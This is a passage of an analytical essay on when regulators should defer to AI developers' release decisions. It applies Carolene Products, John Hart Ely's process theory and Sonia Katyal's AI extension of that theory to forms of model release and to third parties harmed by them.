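# When should regulators defer to AI developers' deployment decisions?

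## What it means for a regulator to defer to an AI developer

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) largely decide for themselves whether to release a new model, when, to whom and with what safeguards. These release decisions matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because the effects reach people who neither build the models nor pay for them. For example, a hospital could lose its records to an attacker who used an AI assistant, even if it had never dealt with the developer.

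A regulator defers to an AI developer when it could change the developer's release decision but lets it stand. Accounts of when it should do so fall into two broad families. On outcome-based accounts, the state should intervene when that is likely to do more good than harm. On process-based accounts, a developer earns deference through how it makes decisions, and loses it if it shuts out people who bear the consequences. Process-based accounts originate in US constitutional law, above all in John Hart Ely's theory that courts should defer to legislatures except to keep the political process open and to protect those it shuts out.

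### What counts as a release

Release is seldom a single event. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges systems that generate text or images along six levels of access. These range from systems that nobody outside the company can use, or perhaps even knows about, to systems whose developers publish every component. More openness makes outside research easier and misuse harder to control. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish four forms of release: internal use, access for selected partners, a public service and open weights.

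Internal use means that only the company that made a model uses it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to be used internally first, partly because AI research is among the most valuable kinds of work to automate. Some systems may never be released, a possibility that *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) also allows for. Outsiders can still be at risk from a model they have never heard of, for instance if its developer loses control of it.

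When a developer opens a model to selected partners, it chooses the users and can cut them off. Its control is imperfect, because partners can share passwords and screens, and the model itself can leak. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and the model leaked twelve days later. A public service works in much the same way but is open to anyone, paying or not. The model stays on the developer's servers, and people reach it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. The developer can watch for abuse, limit use and withdraw the model.

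In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. Anyone with the right hardware can then run and modify the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes this from open source because the developer usually withholds the training code and data. Users can remove the safeguards, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that nobody can revoke the release.

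Developers often release a model in steps, so a regulator can defer to the developer on one step and still question the next. The Chinese developer Moonshot opened its Kimi K3 model as a hosted service on the day it announced it and published the weights eleven days later. OpenAI published the largest set of weights for GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which compares these dates, recommends recording separately when a developer announces a model, opens hosted access and publishes the weights, and when a given kind of user can run them. That last date can be much later than the others, since Moonshot advises using at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, for Kimi K3.

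### Who decides inside the company

Senior executives normally make the decision under a policy that the company wrote. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the "ultimate determination" to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the risk assessment only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the same risk.

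Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) writes that this committee "supposedly" has the power to halt a release. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves new models.

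Outsiders at most advise the developer on its deployment decisions. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, early access to Gemini 3, and Anthropic plans for external reviewers to comment publicly on its risk reports, but both companies still make the final decision themselves. Solaiman observed that the people most affected by AI systems rarely work in large technology companies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes staged release and gated access, the usual compromises, as choices a developer still makes about its own product, and proposes that regulators run the access tiers instead.

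### Deference and its two grounds

The legal scholar Paul Horwitz, in *Three Faces of Deference*, defines deference as a decision-maker substituting someone else's judgment for its own. For a regulator, this means accepting a release decision that it has the power to change. A government with no legal power over releases is therefore not deferring. If a regulator reviews the evidence itself and reaches the same conclusion as the company, it is agreeing with the company rather than deferring to it.

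Horwitz finds two grounds for deference, which often overlap: the other body may know more, or it may have the legal authority to decide.

One reason to defer to AI developers is that they know their models well. They trained the model, ran the tests and can see how customers use it. Solaiman grants that developers probably understand their systems best, but adds that understanding the wider effects takes a range of expertise that one organisation rarely has. A developer can know exactly how often its model succeeds at a hacking task but very little about how a rural hospital stores its backups. This reason for deferring also weakens as a regulator hires its own testers.

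A right to decide does not depend on being correct. *Who Should Decide?* (2024), a chapter of political theory, gives the example of Marc, who may choose which charity gets his money because the money is his. *Two Modes of Judicial Deference* explains what this means for courts. A judge who defers to a legislature's knowledge takes the legislature's view into account but keeps the same standard for a good law. What the chapter calls robust deference changes what the judge ought to do. It may require the judge to give effect to a decision that is not the best one, to preserve a sound division of work between institutions.

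Legislatures get that sort of right from elections. Companies get theirs from ownership and contract, and it is doubtful how far that right extends. Marc's right to waste his own money on a bad charity doesn't let him spend his neighbour's. Ownership is a decent reason to let a developer risk its investors' money, but a much weaker reason to let it risk the hospital's records.

A developer's careful reasoning does not obviously make up for a lack of democratic authorization. In *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) discusses the long document in which Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should behave. He grants that the company did serious work and did it in public, but argues that transparency "is not the same as democratic authorization." Anthropic's own policy recommends that third parties eventually judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, so the company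 does not claim a permanent final say.

Those who receive deference also have duties. Horwitz argues that a body should demand deference only for decisions it reached in the "full and fair exercise" of its authority, and he applies this to other institutions as well as legislatures. In a Supreme Court case about military recruiters on campus, he thought the law schools deserved more deference than they got but may also have fallen short of their own obligations.

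### What a regulator can do instead

The less a regulator intervenes, the more it defers to the developer. A light form of intervention is to require information. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes what the company does to meet the rules in California and the European Union: it publishes an account of how it manages severe risks, writes a report on each covered model and notifies the authorities of certain serious incidents. The developer still decides whether to release a model, though having to explain itself may change its decision.

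Further along, the state can set conditions, such as a safeguard that the model must have or a limit on who may use it. It can delay a release while somebody tests the model, or block it. It can also order a recall of a model already in use. A developer can comply by switching off a hosted service, but once the weights are public, regulators are left with measures like those the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists for the period after release: techniques for tracing which model a modified copy descends from, and access controls at the platforms where people download models. A regulator that defers to a developer can therefore change its mind later if the model is a hosted service, but mostly cannot if the weights are open.

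### Outcomes and processes, in numbers

Suppose a release would gain the company $100 million and its customers $200 million, but cost third parties $400 million. Third parties are people affected by the release who are not the company's investors or customers, or the company itself. The release would lose $100 million overall, even though it would gain $300 million for the company and its customers, the people whose money the company depends on.

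The table varies the loss, and whether the company heard the third parties before it decided.

| Third parties | Company | Users | Effect on third parties | Total | Outcome-based account | Process-based account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored, large loss | +100 | +200 | −400 | −100 | Intervene | Do not defer |
| Heard, large loss | +100 | +200 | −400 | −100 | Intervene | Defer |
| Ignored, smaller loss | +100 | +200 | −250 | +50 | Leave alone | Do not defer |
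| Ignored, gain | +100 | +200 | +50 | +350 | Leave alone | Do not defer |

If the company ignores people who stand to lose 400, its decision is flawed on both accounts, but the remedies differ. An outcome-based regulator would stop the release, or change it until the total is positive. A process-based regulator would object to how the company decided, and would send the decision back for a proper hearing or review it afresh on the outsiders' behalf.

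If the company hears the third parties and releases the model anyway, the total is still −100, so an outcome-based regulator still intervenes. A process-based regulator defers, which many people will find perverse. The usual defence is that somebody loses in any fair procedure, but this works better for legislatures, where a losing group can trade its support on the next bill, than for a company that outsiders meet once. The defence also depends on what "heard" means. A company that reads a thousand comments has not heard anybody if nothing in them could have changed its plans. Even a real hearing can end badly because, as *Who Should Decide?* says, the right people can decide in the right way and still get the answer wrong.

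With a loss of 250, the disagreement is reversed. The release does more good than harm, so an outcome-based regulator leaves it alone and the third parties bear the loss. Yet the company and its users could compensate them in full and still be 50 ahead. If the third parties had had a say, they would presumably have asked for that compensation or for a safeguard. If they instead gain 50 without being consulted, the process is just as closed, but this matters little. Losing deference only means that the regulator reviews the release itself, and it would probably let the release go ahead.

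The best argument for attending to process is that nobody has the figures needed to judge outcomes. Suppose a release produces gains of 300, with a 60% chance that third parties lose 400 and a 40% chance that they lose 200. The expected total is 0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = −20, so blocking the release is worth 20. If the review and the delay cost 30, an outcome-based regulator should let the release go ahead, but a small shift in the odds would reverse that answer. The developer holds much of the evidence for those odds. Outsiders can more easily check whom the developer consulted and what it changed as a result, though the developer can also stage these more easily.

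Developers already apply outcome-based tests to themselves. Anthropic has committed to explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company accept lighter security for a model if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, and concedes that such assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". A company that honestly counts the third parties' 400 will withhold the model, but outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the company counted it.

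Competition also affects the total. *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, an outcome-based analysis of open-weight release, notes that once the Chinese company DeepSeek had published its R1 model, an American developer gained less time by withholding its own. Suppose a rival's model will cause third parties 300 in harm whatever the company does, and will also take half of the 300 that the company and its users would have gained. The release now adds 150 in gains and 100 in harm, so the total is +50 and an outcome-based regulator does not intervene, although the third parties have no more say than before. Any developer can use a rival's release to justify its own in this way, which is perhaps why Anthropic asks for its board's approval when a decision relies heavily on this argument.

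### Third parties, minorities and people under authority

Third parties and minorities are different groups. In the example, the third parties could be nine-tenths of a country, each losing a little, and a majority that size can elect a legislature that will restrain the company. A minority may not be able to do that, and its members may well be customers. If a voice assistant fails to understand speakers of a regional dialect who pay for it every month, it harms a minority but no third party. An argument for protecting groups that are always outvoted therefore does not automatically cover everyone outside a commercial transaction.

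Being affected by a decision also differs from being subject to the authority of whoever makes it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces the idea that affected people should have a say to a maxim of Roman private law, that all must approve what touches all. Taken literally, the maxim would give a say to too many people. *Who Should Decide?* borrows the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of a rejected suitor, who is deeply affected by a marriage but gets no vote on it. A rival firm that loses its customers to a better model is in the same position. If the 400 in the example were rivals' lost profits instead of hospitals' lost records, the process-based case for intervening would be far weaker.

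The competing principle gives a say to those whom a decision commands or coerces. By that test the developer has a claim to a say in the regulator's decisions, but the hospital has no such claim on the developer, which gives it no orders. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, finds neither principle satisfactory, and *Who Should Decide?* rejects both as general rules. The chapter keeps a weaker requirement, that political decision-makers should nearly always take affected interests into account, whether or not the people affected get a vote. This requirement seems the most defensible one for release decisions too. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) lists the safety thresholds for a release among the company decisions that may call for democratic input, and deliberately leaves open which of them do.

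Both principles apply across borders. "Proximity Principle, Adieu", a chapter in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), argues that states now routinely affect people far away and claim authority over some of them, for instance by prosecuting foreigners who counterfeit their currency abroad. A hospital in Nairobi has no vote on an American developer's board or in an American election. Whether the hospital gains anything when a US regulator stops deferring depends on who bears the harm without a say, whether they can protect themselves another way, whether anyone can undo the decision, and whether the state would listen to them any more than the company does.

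## The Carolene Products case and Ely's theory: defer unless some people are shut out

Process-based accounts took their modern form in American constitutional law, where legislatures make the decisions and courts choose whether to defer. Judges can strike down a law that conflicts with the Constitution. But voters elect legislators, while presidents appoint federal judges for life, so a judge needs a good reason to overrule a legislature. The most influential account of what counts as a good reason began with Carolene Products, a case about imitation milk.

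### The ban on filled milk

In the 1920s, American manufacturers sold a cheap substitute for condensed milk, made by replacing milk's butterfat with coconut oil. Congress banned the shipment of this "filled milk" between states in 1923. Carolene Products shipped some anyway, under the name Milnut, and federal prosecutors in Illinois charged the company. Carolene argued that Congress had exceeded its power over commerce and had deprived the company of property without due process. The trial court dismissed the charge, but the government appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court and won in *United States v. Carolene Products Co.* (1938).

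Justice Harlan Fiske Stone, who wrote the Court's opinion, did not decide for himself whether filled milk was harmful. Scientists had testified to Congress, two committees had concluded that the product left people, especially children, undernourished, and about thirty-five states had banned it. Stone held that the choice between honest labels and a ban belonged to Congress, even if labels might have protected shoppers just as well. The committees had found that many buyers could not read the labels and that hotels and boarding houses bought the product in bulk. The company also complained that Congress had left oleomargarine, a butter substitute, alone. Stone answered that a legislature may deal with one abuse without dealing with every similar one.

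Stone then stated a general rule that when a law regulates ordinary business, a court presumes that facts exist to support it, even if the legislature held no hearings. The challenger has to show that no facts, known or reasonably assumed, could give the law a rational basis. Stone thought the case for restricting filled milk was "at least debatable", which was enough to uphold the ban. He left some room for a company to prove that the facts had changed, or that its product was so different from the others that the reason for the ban didn't apply to it. Justice Butler wanted to go further and let Carolene Products show at trial that Milnut was harmless. The company returned in 1944 with arguments that the first case had not dealt with, including that it now added vitamins. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban again because shoppers could still mistake the product for milk.

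Such extreme deference was new. For decades the Court had struck down economic regulation on the grounds that it violated property rights and freedom of contract. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), for example, it overturned a limit on bakers' working hours. It gave way in 1937, when it faced a popular president who proposed to appoint extra justices. *Beyond Carolene Products* (Ackerman, 1985) describes a Court so discredited by this defeat that nobody knew what judicial review was still for. Stone needed grounds for intervening that did not revive the old defense of property and free contract.

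### Footnote four

He sketched them in a footnote to the sentence about rational basis. It has three paragraphs, and he worded all of them cautiously.

The footnote's first paragraph allows for less deference when a law seems on its face to break a specific prohibition in the Constitution, such as those in the Bill of Rights. According to Louis Lusky, the law clerk who worked on the footnote, Stone added this paragraph to win Chief Justice Hughes's vote. It rests on the text of the Constitution and has little to do with process.

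The second paragraph concerns laws that restrict the political processes people normally use to get bad laws repealed. Stone's examples were limits on voting, publishing, political organisations and peaceful assembly. The makers of filled milk could still campaign against the ban, publish pamphlets and vote for candidates who promised to lift it. If Congress had also stopped them from voting, they would have lost the usual remedy for a bad law.

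In the third paragraph Stone discussed laws directed at religious, national or racial minorities. He raised the possibility that prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" keeps ordinary politics from protecting them, and that courts should then examine the law more closely. Roughly, a minority is discrete if others can easily tell who belongs to it, and insular if its members live much of their lives among themselves.

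Stone wrote that the Court did not need to decide the points in the second and third paragraphs yet. The case was about milk and did not raise those questions, so the justices who joined the footnote were speculating. There were only four of them, out of nine. *Is Carolene Products Obsolete?*, by Strauss, explains that Justice Black would not join the part of the opinion that contained the footnote, Butler agreed only with the result, McReynolds dissented, and Cardozo and Reed took no part.

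### Why elected legislatures earn deference

*Toward a Representation-reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review* (Ely, 1978) turned these speculations into a general theory, which Ely expanded in his book *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). John Hart Ely was a Harvard law professor who had clerked for Earl Warren, the chief justice from 1953 to 1969. Warren's Court had intervened often, on voting, free speech, criminal procedure and race. Its critics thought it was imposing its own values, much as the *Lochner* Court had. Ely believed that it had mostly been protecting people who were shut out of the political process, as footnote four had suggested courts might.

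Ely rejected the two views that dominated the debate. The first was that judges should enforce only what the Constitution plainly says. Ely thought this impossible because phrases such as "equal protection of the laws" have no plain meaning that would settle actual cases. The second was that judges should fill the gaps by working out which values are fundamental. He saw no reason to think that appointed lawyers know society's values better than elected officials do. He proposed instead that judges leave the choice of values to the political process and supervise that process.

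On this theory, deference to legislatures depends on elections rather than on legislators' wisdom. If most people think a law treats them unreasonably, they can vote out the politicians who passed it, and politicians know this. Ely thought this mattered more than the older idea that lawmakers behave well because they must live under their own laws, since a majority that feels badly treated can remove its representatives whatever privileges they have kept for themselves. The legislature should therefore lose deference where elections fail to tie its interests to those of the voters.

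Ely offered three arguments for giving judges this job. He began with the Constitution, which he read as overwhelmingly concerned with who decides and how. Of the eleven amendments adopted since 1913, he counted five that extended the vote. He added that attempts to put a particular value beyond the reach of politics had mostly ended badly. The original document protected slavery, which took a war to end, and the prohibition of alcohol lasted only fourteen years. The evidence is more mixed than he suggested. He admitted that the clauses on contracts and private property probably protected substantive values as well as a balance of power, and that the ban on slavery is a moral judgement. For religious freedom, he had to argue that the protection had come to serve mainly small groups such as the Amish.

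His second argument was that judges support democracy when they supervise elections and representation, but not when they choose society's values. His third was that elected politicians are the last people to trust on whether they are blocking their opponents, while judges with life tenure have much less at stake. Ely compared the judge to a referee, who steps in when one team gains an unfair advantage, not when the wrong team scores.

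### Two ways for representation to fail

The first malfunction is that insiders block the channels of political change to stay in power and keep outsiders out. Tennessee's legislators, for instance, had not redrawn their electoral districts since 1901, although people had been moving to the cities for decades. By 1962, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Baker v. Carr* that courts could hear challenges to such districts, a rural vote counted many times as much as an urban one. City voters could hardly fix this at the polls, because the old boundaries kept them from winning.

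In the second, everyone can vote and speak, but a majority keeps treating a minority worse than it treats itself. In 1978 Ely described this as a majority systematically favouring itself at the expense of minorities whose support it does not need. In his later book he added a motive, which Gardbaum summarises as hostility or prejudice towards the minority. For Ely, prejudice included refusing to recognise interests that the two groups share.

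The change matters because it shifts the focus from bargaining power to attitudes, and critics have attacked the two versions on different grounds. Suppose a city puts every waste plant in the same small neighbourhood because the rest of the city can always outvote it. This is a malfunction under the 1978 wording, but under the 1980 wording it is one only if the officials despise the residents or fail to notice that they want clean air as much as anyone else does.

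Losing a vote is not a malfunction on either version. Some theorists thought a minority that keeps losing should bargain harder, since any group willing to trade votes will eventually find allies. In the 1780s, James Madison had similarly hoped that in a country as large and varied as the United States, no single faction would be a majority, so none could oppress the others. Ely replied that black Americans had been the counterexample throughout the country's history. Smaller groups can see themselves as one community, stay united for generations, and never need the votes of the people they exclude.

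### Virtual representation

Ely revived the idea of "virtual representation," which Americans had fought a war against, to explain what a legislature owes to people who cannot punish it. When the colonists complained of taxation without representation, the British answered that Manchester elected no members of Parliament either, yet nobody doubted that Parliament represented it. They said the colonies were represented in the same way.

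Daniel Dulany of Maryland accepted the theory but denied that it applied to the colonies. A tax that ruined the people of Manchester would also fall on voters elsewhere in England, who would resist it and so protect Manchester. A tax on America might not affect any English voters, and could even be popular in England if it lowered taxes there.

Ely argued that the framers of the Constitution went on to use the safeguard Dulany had described. One clause stops a state from treating visitors from other states worse than its own residents. Visitors get no fixed list of rights, but they get whatever the residents have voted for themselves, and the residents can protect that. In the early nineteenth century the Supreme Court treated taxes on goods from other states the same way. It set no maximum rate, but it let a state tax those goods only if it also taxed local ones. Local manufacturers had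 votes and influence, so they would keep the rate down for everybody.

A court that works this way does not have to know the correct tax. It requires the people with power to share the burden and lets them set the amount.

### Outsiders with no vote

The last line of footnote four cites two cases that have nothing to do with racial or religious minorities. Law & Liberty's *About Those Strange Citations at the End of Footnote 4* finds these references odd. They make sense if Stone was making a broader point about decisions that burden people the decision-maker does not answer to.

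In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), Maryland had taxed the operations of every bank it had not chartered, mainly the Bank of the United States, which Congress had created. Chief Justice John Marshall struck down the tax, arguing that a power to tax is a power to destroy. Yet he said Maryland could still tax the bank's land, as long as it taxed the land like all other real property in the state. Students find this baffling, since a tax on land can destroy a bank too.

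Ely explained it through virtual representation. If the bank owned 1% of the taxable land in Maryland, the legislature could take $50,000 from it through a uniform land tax only by taking $4.95 million from everyone else, nearly all of them voters or people with influence over voters. A special tax on outside banks could take the same $50,000 without any voter paying. The danger was that the legislature could single the bank out, whatever the size of the tax.

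Like other companies, the Bank of the United States had officers, employees and shareholders who could speak up for it. But it was bound to lose the political fight over Maryland's tax, because almost nobody else in the state would have to pay it. Even a rich and well-connected institution can therefore need protection on some questions but not others. Ely doubted, however, that the Court would have shown the bank such concern if it had not been an arm of the federal government.

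The other case was *South Carolina v. Barnwell* (1938), which Stone had decided ten weeks before *Carolene Products*. South Carolina banned trucks wider than 90 inches or heavier than 20,000 pounds from its highways. Other states generally allowed a width of 96 inches, so the rule was a serious obstacle to truckers driving through. Stone wrote in a footnote that such rules are suspect because, when a burden falls mainly on people outside a state, its legislators do not feel the political pressure that normally restrains them. He still upheld the limits because they also applied to large numbers of truckers inside South Carolina, who could complain to their own representatives.

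*Barnwell* also shows where the safeguard is weak. If local farmers had all driven trucks 88 inches wide, the rule would have treated everyone alike on paper and cost the farmers nothing. Equal treatment protects outsiders only if some insiders are in the same position. It is therefore easy to argue that a law unfairly burdens outsiders but hard to settle the question, as in the current disputes over how state AI laws such as Colorado's affect companies based elsewhere.

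Outsiders may also have representation elsewhere. A trucker from Georgia could not vote in South Carolina but could vote for Congress, which can override state rules on interstate traffic. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not apply a federal law on wages and working hours to state governments. Ely thought the states were safe without that ruling, because the same law covered a vast number of private employers, who would keep Congress from asking too much. A foreigner harmed by an American law has neither kind of protection.

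### Does the theory depend on values after all?

Laurence Tribe, another Harvard law professor, objected in *The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Constitutional Theories* (1980) that nobody can apply such a theory without making the value judgements it tells judges to avoid. He noted that the Constitution itself openly protects some substantive commitments, such as religious freedom and property. He also argued that before judges can say someone has been wrongly left out of a decision, they need a view about who should take part and why it matters that they do.

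The difficulty is clearest with the second malfunction. Pickpockets are a small and unpopular group, and the law treats them harshly, as many laws once treated Catholics. Nobody wants courts to rescue the pickpockets, even though the two groups lose votes equally often. Distinguishing them requires a value judgement that practising a religion deserves protection and stealing wallets does not.

Ely anticipated part of this criticism. He granted that fair participation can be called a value, but argued that it is the right one for courts to enforce because the Constitution is mainly concerned with it, enforcing it supports democracy, and judges are well placed to do so. This is a good answer to the charge that he contradicted himself, but it leaves open which groups judges should protect.

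Ely tried to supply that as well in *Democracy and Distrust*. A judge can ask whether a law serves some purpose apart from harming the people it burdens. Laws against burglary and pickpocketing pass this test because they obviously protect people's homes and belongings. The test doesn't settle the matter when people disagree about whether the purpose is legitimate. Legislators who punished gay couples often said that they were upholding public morality. A judge who accepts that as a legitimate purpose will find no malfunction, while rejecting it means taking a side in the moral argument.

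Another way to avoid the problem would be to define legislators as prejudiced if they never seriously considered the other side, whatever they ended up believing. Ackerman tested this idea with an imaginary campaign to reverse *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against racial segregation in schools. The campaigners are sincere, have read the best legal criticism of *Brown*, and take their arguments to Congress. He expected most members to dismiss them with a catchphrase. Under the proposed definition, the campaigners would be victims of prejudice and entitled to the courts' protection. Ackerman concluded that a prejudice ultimately differs from a principle in its moral content.

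Tribe and Ackerman are right about this, but their point is limited. A judge who holds that religion is no reason to tax people more has made a substantive judgement, but has still not decided how high taxes should be, what they should pay for, or whether milk may contain coconut oil. Ely's theory requires some starting values about whose interests count. Judges who follow it can then leave most other values to politics, which few rival theories allow.

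### Are discrete and insular groups really the weakest?

Ackerman accepted that courts must act when officials keep people from voting or speaking. His main objection was that once members of a minority vote as often as anyone else, being discrete and insular usually helps the group politically.

Ackerman's reasoning starts from the free-rider problem. A lobby benefits every member of a group, even those who give it nothing, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Suppose two groups each have 12% of the population, but one is close-knit and the other scattered. Members of the close-knit group are more likely to see membership as part of who they are, and may give $25 to its cause as a matter of self-respect. If they refuse, their neighbours hear about it. The group can reach its members cheaply through its churches, businesses and unions, and can choose leaders who have already proved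 themselves there. If its members are also concentrated geographically, Ackerman reckoned, they could be a majority or a decisive bloc in 20 to 30 of the 435 congressional districts, while the scattered group might be decisive in none.

Visibility can similarly help a group organise. Black Americans in the 1980s could not avoid racism by hiding their race, so protest was the only way to reduce it. Gay people could often keep their sexuality private, and those who did escaped some hostility but left organisers with fewer possible supporters.

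Ackerman's examples fit into a grid:

| | Members live closely together | Members are spread through society |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for others to identify | Black Americans | Women |
| Hard for others to identify | Gay people, to some extent | People in poverty |

Footnote four of Carolene Products is about "discrete and insular minorities", meaning groups whose members are easy to identify and interact mostly with one another. Bruce Ackerman argued in "Beyond Carolene Products" that, once everyone can take part in politics, groups lacking one or both of these traits will have more reason to complain.

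He allowed one exception. If voters are so prejudiced that they would punish their representative for any deal with the minority's representatives, nobody will trade votes with the minority's representatives, and their seats are worthless. He thought this required very intense prejudice in a great many districts, and that the United States was leaving such conditions behind.

*Carolene Products* fits Ackerman's argument rather well. Critics have long regarded the ban as a favour to dairy farmers, and The American Spectator's *A Constitutional Double-Standard on Minorities* calls it "rank special-interest legislation". If so, the losers included everyone who would have bought the cheaper product, many of them poor. They were numerous, scattered and hard to organise, and each lost too little to bother writing to Congress. Stone deferred because he took the political process to be working normally,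 but in Ackerman's account scattered consumers normally lose in that process.

Ackerman also noticed that a group's size matters in any theory based on fair bargaining. A group with 12% of the vote can expect to win sometimes. Jehovah's Witnesses, whom he put at 0.5%, can expect much less even if nobody dislikes them, and a single dissenter can expect nothing. A court that only tried to reproduce the results of fair bargaining would give the least help to the smallest minorities.

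This serious weakness in the 1978 wording helps explain why Ackerman wanted courts to protect racial and religious minorities on openly moral grounds instead.

Ely's defenders have some answers to Ackerman. By Ackerman's own figures, the House of Representatives had 21 black members in 1984, up from two in the early 1950s, but that was under 5% of the seats for nearly 12% of the population, so organisation was still far from making up for prejudice. Ackerman also measures a group's strength across politics as a whole, but a group can be strong in general and helpless on one issue, as the Bank of the United States was on one tax. A minority with 25 votes in Congress may do well on farm subsidies and still lose every time on policing.

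If courts measured power issue by issue, they would also have less reason to withdraw protection from a group because of its victories on other issues. *The Price of Victory*, an article on the gay rights movement, points out that if courts protect only the powerless, a group risks losing its legal protection as soon as it starts to win elections. For this reason, the article would largely abandon the test of political powerlessness.

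Ely wrote in *Democracy and Distrust* that if women failed to protect themselves against sex discrimination in future, it would be because they chose not to, not because they couldn't. Ackerman is more persuasive here. Millions of people can each want a law repealed but decide that joining the campaign isn't worth an evening a week, so a judge shouldn't take their inaction as a sign that they chose the law.

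### Which version survives

In *The Puzzling Resistance to Political Process Theory* (1991), the legal historian Michael Klarman reviewed a decade of attacks on Ely's theory and concluded that its broader claims had held up fairly well. Others are less confident. *Polarization, Victimization, and Judicial Review* describes the theory as a pretty good explanation of judicial review that lawyers had until recently.

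The first malfunction has held up best. Objecting to officials who rig the rules for removing them from office requires few contested values, and Ackerman expressly exempted this part of the footnote from his criticism. *The Elysian Foundations of Election Law* (2011) calls Ely's work a landmark. Tribe's objection still applies in borderline cases, since somebody has to decide whether prisoners, teenagers or resident foreigners should be allowed to vote.

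Virtual representation has also survived, and courts can apply it without listing which groups deserve protection. A court can ask whether the people who made a decision, or those who can remove them, bear the same burden as the people who had no say. The burden can be shared to different degrees, as the trucks in *Barnwell* show, but how far it is shared is largely a question of fact.

The phrase "discrete and insular minorities" has held up worst. It describes groups that American officials had kept from voting, and it is a poor guide to who loses once everyone can vote. A better test would be whether the people who bear a burden can organise against it and find allies on that issue. It would also explicitly exclude losers who have no claim, such as pickpockets.

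None of this establishes that courts will do better than the legislatures they correct. Doerfler and Moyn (2022) argue that there is little historical reason, and no theoretical reason, to expect judges to do more than legislators against entrenched discrimination. Much of the record supports them. In *Dred Scott* (1857) the Supreme Court held that black Americans could not be citizens, while Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964 and the Voting Rights Act in 1965. But the Court decided *Brown* ten years before the Civil Rights Act, and state legislators who owed their seats to old boundaries were never likely to redraw them unprompted. Ely's case for judges is therefore much stronger for the first malfunction than for the second. Incumbents have a personal stake in who can vote them out, and judges mostly do not. Judges may share the prejudice behind the second malfunction, so they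 have no such advantage in correcting it.

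## Katyal's proposal to extend the theory from legislatures to AI companies

Ely wrote about courts and legislatures. In *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Sonia Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, applied his theory to AI. She argues that AI exposes minorities to much the same danger that footnote four described, and so should be subject to independent review. Her essay is mainly about software that makes decisions about people, such as how much help a disabled person gets. A release decision can also harm people who were not the subject of any decision. How far the theory applies to release decisions depends on why regulators should defer to a company at all.

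### Representation in the data and in the decision

Katyal starts from three trends: privatization, prediction and automation. Governments hand more of their work to private contractors, organisations of all kinds try to predict what people will do, and software increasingly makes the decision itself. The combination worries her because it moves power away from the rules that normally restrain it. For example, a benefits office must respect people's constitutional rights, but the company that wrote its software often doesn't have to. The company can also refuse to explain the software by calling it a trade secret, so someone who loses benefits may never find out why.

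Katyal then compares training data to a legislature. If the past records used to train a model leave out a group, the model will tend to serve that group badly. She treats this as a failure of representation, much like a parliament in which the group has no members. A model can also reproduce past discrimination found in the records. If an industry has always promoted men over women, a model that learns from its promotions will predict better careers for men.

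The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a group can appear very often in the data and still have no say. In Katyal's own example, Pennsylvania officials used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to decide which families needed child welfare services. People referred black families to the authorities more often, sometimes over something as small as a missed doctor's appointment, so those families were probably overrepresented in the data. More representation of that kind would not have helped them. Better data also would not help a hospital that loses its records to an attacker with an AI assistant, because its managers object to not being consulted rather than to the training data.

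Ely's idea of virtual representation applies better to AI companies. Katyal wants those who review a decision to be institutionally separate from those who make it, as a court is from a legislature. Where people have no legal claim they could take to court, she would set up independent "quasi-judicial" bodies to review decisions roughly as a court does. She would also let reviewers demand measures that correct existing inequalities. This goes well beyond Ely, who wanted judges to leave most such choices to politics.

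### Two lawsuits against public agencies

Katyal's best evidence comes from two lawsuits. In West Virginia, a 27-year-old woman with severe developmental disabilities received $130,000 from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. A contractor then began using a proprietary algorithm, which cut the amount to $72,000, too little for her to stay in her family home. A federal court agreed that this violated her right to due process. The contractor had neither disclosed which factors the algorithm used nor explained her result.

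Houston's school district scored its teachers with a program from the software company SAS, and twelve of them lost their jobs with little explanation. Experts who saw the source code concluded that teachers had no meaningful way to verify their scores. The court accepted the due process argument and wrote that the proper remedy for such a policy was to overturn it. The case settled a few months later.

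In both cases, the decision-maker was a public body bound by constitutional due process. The courts reviewed how the Medicaid programme and the public schools used private software, and neither asked whether the contractor should have sold it. A private school that dismissed twelve teachers on the same scores would have owed them whatever their contracts and employment law provided, but not constitutional due process. Katyal herself complains that companies often escape obligations that bind the government. Her cases show that courts can make officials explain an automated decision, but not that anyone may review a company's decision to release the software.

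### Who checks a data protection impact assessment

Katyal cites the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, as an example of independent review that also covers private companies. It requires a data protection impact assessment before an organisation processes personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. In her reading, the "controller" who writes the assessment is separate from the organisation that processes the data, and so is in a position like a judge's.

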